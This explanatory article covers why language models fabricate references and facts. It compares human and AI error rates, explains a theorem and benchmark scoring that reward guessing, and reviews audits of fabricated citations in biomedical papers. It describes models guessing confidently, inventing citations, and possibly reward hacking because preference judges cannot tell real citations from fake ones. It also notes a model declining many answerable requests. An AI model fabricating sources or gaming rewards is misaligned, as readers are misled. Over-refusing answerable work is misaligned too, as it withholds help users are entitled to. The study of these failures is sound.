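# Hallucination and the reliability of AI-written science and news

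## What hallucination is, and why readers rely on text they have not checked

A hallucination, as AI researchers use the word, is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chat products such as ChatGPT, produces. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, with the same sort of names, dates and references, so the wording gives readers little help in telling them apart. This causes particular trouble in science and news, where people rely on text that they have neither the time nor the means to check. Invented references have already reached the scientific record in large numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, put the total for 2025 at roughly 147,000 in four large collections of papers.

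A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has learned from a very large body of text which tokens tend to follow which. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. No step involves looking anything up. Much of the output is still true, because true statements recur in the training text and the model has learned many of them. But the process can go wrong when the model has to supply a reference. According to *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the model combines names and terms that often occur together in a field, such as the surname "Vaswani" and the conference "NeurIPS" in machine learning. Because references follow a rigid template, the result looks like a real reference whether or not the paper exists.

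An AI assistant is a chat product built on such a model, and it can usually search the web. When search is on, the software sends a query, fetches documents and gives their text to the model before it writes. This is called retrieval, and it gives the model real titles to copy and real passages to paraphrase. But the model still writes token by token, and it can garble a passage, use an outdated page, or add a sentence that comes from none of the pages. Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

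### Four kinds of error

Suppose that two fictional researchers, Okafor and Lind, published an article in 2019 called "Evening caffeine and sleep onset in hospital nurses". They found that nurses who drank coffee after 6 p.m. took eleven minutes longer to fall asleep. An AI-written text on the subject could go wrong in four ways.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The work does not exist. | "Okafor and Lind (2021), 'Caffeine withdrawal and insomnia in surgeons'." Nobody wrote this article. |
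| Reference error | The work exists, but some detail of the reference is wrong. | The list of references dates the 2019 article to 2016. |
| Unsupported citation | The work exists, but it does not contain what the text cites it for. | "Coffee causes chronic insomnia in adults (Okafor and Lind, 2019)." |
| False or outdated statement with no source | The statement is wrong and offers nothing to look up. | "The hospital bans coffee on evening shifts," months after the hospital lifted the ban. |

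In practice, they differ in how much work each takes to catch. A search for the title exposes most fabricated references within a minute, which is why Zhao and colleagues chose to count them. But databases miss real works and software misreads titles, so some references to real works fail to match any record. Zhao and colleagues found a small, steady number of these unmatched references in papers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

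Reference errors have also long occurred without AI. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known machine-learning paper, *AugMix*, in 16 conference papers. The mistake probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title. Such an error is a nuisance, but readers can usually still find the work.

Unsupported citations are harder to check because the reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort wrong citations of real works into nine categories. Some errors are obvious once the reader sees the source, such as a changed number or a reversed finding. Others require a close reading, as in their example of a finding about Twitter that is cited as a finding about all social media. They consider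 wrong citations of real works harder to detect automatically than invented sources, and less studied. Zhao and colleagues believe they are also more common, although their own count covers only titles that do not exist. When a false statement has no source at all, the reader has to search for the evidence without a citation to start from.

### What stands in for checking

Hardly any readers can rerun the heart drug trial they read about in a paper, or were in the room for the council vote they read about in the news. They rely instead on signs that someone closer to the facts has checked them. In science, these signs are the reference list and peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal publishes it. In news, they are the reporter's byline, the knowledge that an editor has read the story, and the newspaper's habit of publishing corrections.

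These signs were always less reliable than they looked. Long before language models existed, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned about reference numbers: "those little numbers may be no more than the trappings of credibility." He added that the sources behind them were "occasionally even imaginary". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) opens with the passage.

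Xu and colleagues received 94 valid responses to a survey of researchers. Of the respondents, 41.5% admitted to pasting entries into their reference lists without checking them, though 91.5% said authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, and the true figures may well be worse because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys of this kind. The reviewers' behaviour is understandable, since checking is slow and they are not paid for it. Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand, and an ordinary paper has 30 to 50 references.

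The reader trusts the reviewer, who trusts the author. This made some sense when a well-formed reference took effort to produce, because the reference suggested that the author had at least seen the work or another paper that cited it. A language model produces well-formed references without that effort, so references pasted from one are not evidence that the author has seen either.

Published corrections are a weak safeguard too, and the absence of one is not good evidence that a story is accurate. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, followed up 1,220 newspaper stories in which the people quoted or consulted had found factual errors. The newspapers had published corrections for just 23, or just under 2%, partly because only about one source in ten tells the newspaper about an error. Even among 130 stories whose sources said they had reported an error, only four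 received a correction. Maier, who set out these figures in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* in 2009, also noted that most American editors and reporters believed a correction "always" follows a detected error.

### How often people get it wrong

AI-written text replaces text that already had errors, so its error rate means little without a human rate for comparison. There is a good estimate for medical papers. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that compared 32,074 statements in the medical literature with their cited sources. They estimated that 16.9% of the statements were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%.

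The authors speak of "quotations", by which they mean any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it has quotation marks. They left out technical slips such as misspelled names and wrong page numbers, the reference errors of the table above. What they did count falls into three groups:

- Major errors (8.0%), where the source does not back the claim at all. An early study gives the example of a paper that called immediate memory span "intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder.
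- Minor errors (7.8%), where a detail is off but the claim roughly stands. One paper referred to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.
- Secondary quotations (5.3%), where the reference leads to a review article or similar work that itself took the claim from somewhere else.

The major errors are close to the table's category of unsupported citations, so human authors made this kind of error in about one in twelve quotations. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so AI can have had almost no part in them. The error rate did not improve over that period, and a journal's prestige is only a weak predictor of it.

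An older, higher figure of 25.4%, from Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, still circulates. The rate fell to 16.9% in the update because the calculation changed. Papers cite the same work 1.56 times on average, but many of the underlying studies had reported only the number of references. For those studies, the authors estimated the number of quotations, which enlarges the denominator and lowers the rate. The same method gave 17.0% for the 28 studies in the 2015 review. Individual studies vary widely, and the authors expect a new one to find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. I am therefore wary of any claim that an AI system beats "the human rate" by a few percentage points.

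The largest study of newspaper accuracy is Maier's. He and his colleagues sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to a main source of each story, with a questionnaire, and 3,287 came back. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) report in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* that the sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. These errors included misquotations (21% of stories), inaccurate headlines (15%), wrong numbers (13%) and misspellings (10%). The sources also marked "subjective" errors, where the facts were right but the story misled, in 46.5% of stories. Their most common complaint was that essential information was missing. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that 61% of stories had at least one error of either kind.

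Most of these errors were small. Sources rated the factual ones 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The method also depends on the opinions of people with a stake in the story, and earlier research had found that reporters often disputed what their sources called errors. But sources can only catch mistakes about things they know. When 54 items from Irish newspapers were checked without relying on sources, 25 were found free of error, which is in line with the American result.

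### Errors per claim and errors per document

The 48% error rate for newspapers is a share of stories, while the 16.9% rate for medical papers is a share of single statements, so the figures do not show that newspapers are nearly three times as unreliable. A long document contains many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can leave a large share of documents with at least one error.

If a share *p* of claims is wrong, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a text of *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of claims are wrong, that chance is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, for an article of 40 claims, and 63% for one of 100. A publisher that wanted no more than one in twenty of its 40-claim articles to contain an error would need an error rate of about one claim in 780. By the same formula, at the medical rate of 16.9% per quotation, almost every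 paper with 30 quotations would have at least one wrong. Baethge and Jergas had planned to report the share of papers with an error, but too few of the studies gave it.

The assumption that errors are independent is rarely quite true. A reporter who has misunderstood a subject will get several things wrong in one story, and so will a model that has retrieved the wrong page. If 1% of claims are wrong and each article makes 40 claims, the share of articles with an error could be as high as 40%, if no article has more than one, or as low as 1%, if every claim in those articles is wrong. Maier's data show some clustering. His stories averaged 1.36 errors each, according to a table that Jonathan Stray reproduces on his website. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 74% of stories would have had at least one, but Maier found errors in only 61%.

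AI companies and outside testers measure errors both by claim and by response. European broadcasters, for instance, counted flawed answers when they tested AI assistants on the news. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both measures for 2025 models. The model o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major error. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The response figures count only major errors. With seven or eight claims per response and a 4.5% chance of error in each, about 29% of responses would have at least one error of some size if the errors were independent.

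OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a flawed response between system cards, the documents in which it publishes test results for its models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counted responses with at least one major factual error, on prompts representative of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) counted responses with at least one factual error of any size, on prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them. Comparing the two sets of percentages therefore would not show whether ChatGPT had become more reliable. The 2025 card also reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, in five subject areas that include current events and academic essays. If that is a rate per claim and errors are independent, a 40-claim article could still have up to a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

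## Why language models invent facts and references

A language model that writes a reference without searching has thoroughly learned the form of references and the names in each field, but the paper the user needs may have appeared in its training text once or not at all.

Suppose a user asks for a study on evening caffeine and nurses' sleep, the subject of the fictional article by Okafor and Lind. References start with a surname, so the model's reply does too, and the surname is most likely that of someone who publishes on sleep. If the model picks "Lind", the name becomes part of the text it continues, which makes Lind's usual co-authors more probable. A recent year follows. Titles in sleep research draw on a small stock of words, so "Caffeine intake and sleep quality in shift workers" is a probable title whether or not an article with that title exists. A plausible journal is easy to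 name because a few dozen journals publish most such work. No pattern predicts the digits in the page numbers and the DOI (digital object identifier, the permanent code that leads to an article online), so unless the model has memorised them, it writes digits that only look right. Once it has written a surname and a year, the model is very unlikely to continue with "I can't find such a study".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chat products for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three plausible but wrong titles. ChatGPT named the right university but the wrong year, and gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*.

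Even when a model names a real paper, it tends to get some details right and invent others. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, collected 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. A likely reason is that the first author and the year appear wherever anyone cites the paper, while the full list of authors appears much less often. Other responses gave a real title with another paper's identifier, as when one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue in heart disease with the database number of a paper on orthodontics.

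Topaz and colleagues found little sign that models repeat fabricated references from their training text, even though published papers now contain many of them. They tested models on 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, and the models almost never reproduced it. When the models did fabricate a reference, it was generally a new one.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

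Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that a base model would make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if every sentence in its training text were true. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits the model to a large body of text.

The argument rests on a link between writing true statements and recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as "judged valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "judged false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

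error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model, when it writes, produces an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model puts on the wrong side of the threshold. The factor of 2 is there because true statements and errors each make up half of the test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, and a birthday has 364 of them.
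- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

In the proof, a misclassified item is either an error with too much probability or a true statement with too little. Errors with too much probability add directly to the error rate. When true statements have too little, the missing probability cannot have gone to statements above the threshold, or δ would be large. Valid statements below the threshold can together hold only |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must have gone to errors.

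Suppose a model has learned the birthdays asked for in 80% of its questions and none of the other 20%, and always answers with a date. For the people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, it gives each day a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date for them, including the true one. True statements make up half the test and a fifth of them concern these people, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Each question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the next term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore twice the misclassification rate minus 0.5%, or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%, just above the bound.

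A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate what share of questions will fall outside what the model has learned. If 20 of the first 100 birds on a birdwatcher's list belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further questions will concern people whose birthday never appears. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will get at least roughly that share wrong. For N training statements, they subtract a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, as well as 2/364 and δ. With 100 million statements, the correction is 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%. With 10,000, it is 90 points, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. The theorem extends Kalai and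 Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

In this framework, a model can make errors because it is badly suited to a task as well as because it lacks facts, and the same bound applies. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

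The theorem applies to base models, while the public uses models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in their sense, so δ would be large and the bound would not require it to make errors. Later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore explains why errors arise in base models, but not why they remain in finished products.

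A second difficulty, more important for references, is that the theorem about facts that appear once gives little reason to expect models to invent references on well-studied subjects, yet they do. The theorem assumes that each fact has a single right answer with no pattern behind it, which is true of an obscure paper's page numbers. But a request for "a study on depression and sleep" has hundreds of right answers, and the best-known of them appear many times in any large body of text, so a model could name one of those.

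### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues' second argument concerns post-training, the later stages in which companies turn a base model into a useful assistant. Developers compare models on public tests called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it has no answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, that response may still score below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

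*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalizing wrong answers. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints 2.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain.

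| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, ordinary benchmark | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams still do. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring language models in a similar way, with the confidence threshold stated in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. They want the rule applied to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because they doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the main rankings still reward guessing.

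"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a test's stated confidence threshold need not be ideal, even though critics could object that any particular threshold is arbitrary and that a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong birthday. If models are told the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model.

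A more serious weakness is that the argument is theoretical. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's score on most benchmarks, but they do not train a model under the new rule and measure whether it hallucinates less. Benchmark scores also do not show what a company rewarded during training. A rival explanation does not depend on benchmarks. Companies train models towards the answers that human or automated judges prefer, and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to a judge who does not look it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out this explanation and a way to test it, by following the same base models through successive training stages. If invented citations became more common as preference training went on, the rewards would be a more likely cause than missing knowledge. The study also uses questions that have no correct citation,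 so a model can only abstain or invent one.

The two explanations agree that the model often has some usable sign that its answer may be wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested this with concepts that do not exist. Models got it wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, but hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The main models were fairly old open ones, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but the gap is hard to explain by ignorance alone. The same seems to hold for references. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues cut the rate of false discoveries by 20–30% by asking the model indirect questions about a reference it had given and checking whether the answers were consistent.

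### How often current models guess

The best current evidence on guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects in areas such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, and 25 counts as partially correct. The models cannot search. The instructions tell them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

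Models vary widely in how often they follow these instructions. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

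The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, whether it was wrong, partially right or abstained. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of its answers were false. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

To calculate how many questions a model got wrong, one also needs its accuracy. Artificial Analysis publishes that for some models, along with a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, the highest of any model. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy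 was the second highest, so it must be between 65% and 79%.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but it gets fewer questions wrong because it has fewer questions left to guess on. The questions are deliberately hard, so none of these figures is the error rate an ordinary user would see.

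Which model looks best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts one point for each, the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule at *t* = 0.5, and puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon by 67 to 54. At *t* = 0.75 the two would be about level, at 43 and 44. At *t* = 0.9, where the penalty is nine points, Gemini 4 Argon would lead with about 29, Carbon would have 16 and Claude Fable 5.2 would fall to −29. Nobody told the models about these penalties, and they might have answered more cautiously if someone had. Still, for somebody who needs a fact for print and has no time to check it, the nine-point penalty is more realistic than the one-point penalty.

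Developers can clearly reduce guessing if they want to. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Public benchmarks may encourage guessing, but how each company trains its models evidently matters a great deal too. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all face the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. The benchmarks have also begun to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main ranking now gives 5% of its weight to avoiding wrong guesses on these questions, though accuracy on them still gets 10%.

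### What happens when researchers ask for references

In the first well-known experiment, in 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, often by attaching real authors' names to titles that did not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts this study and several later ones, which found that fabrication rates vary widely by subject. When Linardon and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on mental health, it fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In economics, GPT-3.5 became less reliable as requests became more specialised.

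We would expect this pattern if models invent most on the subjects with the least training text. The evidence is not conclusive, because a less-studied disorder also has fewer real papers to name. But models are least reliable on the subjects where people using them to find literature are least likely to spot a false reference.

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full, without web search. They then searched four bibliographic databases for every title the models gave. Across all models, 55.4% of responses gave a title that none of the databases contained. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a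 small model from the French company Mistral.

These rates may be higher than a researcher would see in practice. In 50 of the 69 passages, the printed reference was itself fabricated, and some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports. The prompt also required a complete reference, which left little room for a vaguer but honest answer. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

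Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. As with AA-Omniscience, the result depends on the denominator. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined, fabricated a smaller share of the references it gave.

The same result shows a drawback of abstention. Claude Opus 4.8 named a real paper in at most 38% of its responses, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 named one and gave a working identifier in 77.6%. So Opus 4.8 probably declined many requests it could have met. *PhantomBench* similarly found that the models most ready to abstain on nonexistent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. This is the best argument against simply training models to say "I don't know" more often. Fewer false answers are worth having, but a model that cannot tell well enough which of its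 answers are false will also withhold many good ones. Kalai and colleagues' rule would at least expose this, because a model would miss the points for questions it could have answered but abstained on.

### What retrieval prevents

Retrieval addresses the cause of invented references, because when a real paper's record is in the model's context, the most probable continuation is the real title. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. Retrieval should help most with obscure papers, which models are least likely to have memorised.

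Search helps only if the model uses it, and in many products the model itself decides when to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may not use its tools when it needs them. It may also search badly if it does not recognise an abbreviation or technical term in the question. Sometimes the search finds nothing useful, and a model whose training rewarded guesses may then still guess.

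A model can make copying errors even after a successful search. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt the records as it processes them. Topaz and colleagues' results suggest that if the search returns only a title and a first author, the model may well fill in the co-authors itself. They recommend that the search return the full record. Having the software put the database's record straight into the reference list is safer still, because the model then chooses the paper but never retypes the details.

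Training models to use search may make them invent more references when search is off. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, on research-level mathematics without internet access. The newer versions cited far more works, so the number of fabricated references per response rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three of them, even where the share of references that were fabricated did not rise. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so without those tools the models keep citing and make up references they would otherwise have looked up. If this is right, a user without web search could get more invented references from a newer model than from an older one.

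Nor does retrieval rule out unsupported citations, since a model can copy a real paper's details perfectly and still misstate what the paper found.

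## How many scientific references point to works that do not exist

Asking a model for references in an experiment doesn't show how many invented ones reach published papers, because authors can look up the works and delete those that don't exist. Two large audits from May 2026 searched papers for fabricated references. Both found that these became much more common from mid-2024, but their rates differ. For PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, one audit's rate is about twenty times the other's.

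### Checking references by their identifiers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the test of 26 models on biomedical passages, began the first audit after he missed a fabricated reference. He told the Chinese journalist Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that such tools invent references and checked every reference, but the journal's editor asked about one that turned out not to exist.

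Topaz and four colleagues published the audit in *The Lancet* as a research letter, "Fabricated citations". Their software went through PubMed Central's Open Access subset from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, which held 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references, according to HealthDay (2026). Of the references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. The team excluded the other 23%.

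CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software checked the references. It fetched the record for each reference's identifier from PubMed and from Crossref, a registry of published works, and scored how closely the record matched the printed reference. Suppose a paper cites the nonexistent "Caffeine withdrawal and insomnia in surgeons" with the identifier of an article about hip replacements. The texts differ, so the software flags the reference. A series of filters, which included a language model, then removed references that differed for harmless reasons, such as an abbreviated title. The software searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. The team classed a reference as fabricated if the search found nothing, and as a reference error if it found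 the work, since only the identifier was wrong.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, with a steep rise over the three years.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The twelvefold rise reported in headlines is in the number of fabricated references, which Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) charts by month. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold.

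Of the affected papers, 246 had three or more fabricated references and the rest had one or two. In the most striking case, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in an open-access cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check did not exist. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists.

Review articles had a "fabrication rate" 57% higher than other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000 papers. These figures probably count papers with at least one fabricated reference, not the references themselves. The audit found 11.4 such papers per 10,000 overall, which is a plausible average of the two rates. It found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which could hardly be their average unless nearly every paper were a review. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz told Lin, and so more chances to include a fabricated reference. The comparison therefore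 does not show that a given reference in a review is more likely to be fabricated.

The audit could not determine who or what had made up the references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (companies that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes. One pattern looks like the work of a paper mill. In 2025 the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

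The Lancet audit's main evidence that AI is responsible is timing, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The team argues that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so AI-assisted ones would appear from mid-2024. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release is June 2023, which leaves about a year unexplained. Researchers may have taken time to adopt the tools. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit found the same turning point, suggest that the sharp rise came when AI products began to search the web and collect citations automatically. If so, tools that fabricate a smaller share of references may still have increased the total number of fabrications, because authors relied on them to find more of their citations.

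### False alarms among 97 million references

Fabricated references are so rare that even a very accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Nearly all of the 97.1 million references are genuine, so a check that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000 (a specificity of 99.99%) would raise about 9,700 false alarms. That is more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references that the Lancet team reported. If the check also flagged 4,046 references that really were fabricated, only 29% of its flags would be correct. Topaz told Lin that false alarms were the hardest technical problem of the project.

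The team estimated its method's precision at 91%, which would mean that about 3,680 of the 4,046 flagged references were fabricated and about 360 were false alarms. That is about one false alarm for every 270,000 references checked. The team validated the method on 500 records, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, objected that the letter gives too few details of how the team did this. But if the 500 were a random sample of flagged references, the margin of error on the 91% would be only about 2.5 percentage points either way.

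False alarms at this rate would make the rise look smaller than it was. Across all 2.47 million papers, 360 false alarms come to about 1.5 per 10,000. If they occurred evenly over time, they would account for more than a third of the 2023 rate of 4, but less than 3% of the early 2026 rate of 56.9. Without them, the rate would have risen about 22-fold, from 2.5 to 55.4.

Ready-made reference checkers perform much worse. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references that they had already checked by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 had some fault. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but wrongly flagged 36 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged the fewest, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 faulty ones. At HalluCiteChecker's false-alarm rate, a tool would wrongly flag about 27 million genuine references in the Lancet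 audit. The test was small and used documents chosen for their problems, but no plausible correction would make such a tool fit for counting rare errors without a further check.

Software that misreads PDFs causes many false alarms. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. In November, he withdrew the finding in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His first program had often joined a reference's identifier to the text after it, which made valid identifiers fail. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 citations it had flagged, İlter could trace 731 to entries in the authors' source files, and none of these was fabricated. The Lancet team avoided this problem by using references that PubMed Central stores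 as structured data.

The Lancet team did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references its software missed. Precision is much easier to measure, because researchers can check a sample of the flagged references. To measure recall, they also have to find fabricated references among the ones the software did not flag. If one in a thousand of those were fabricated, a random sample of 500 would probably contain none.

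### Measuring the excess over a baseline

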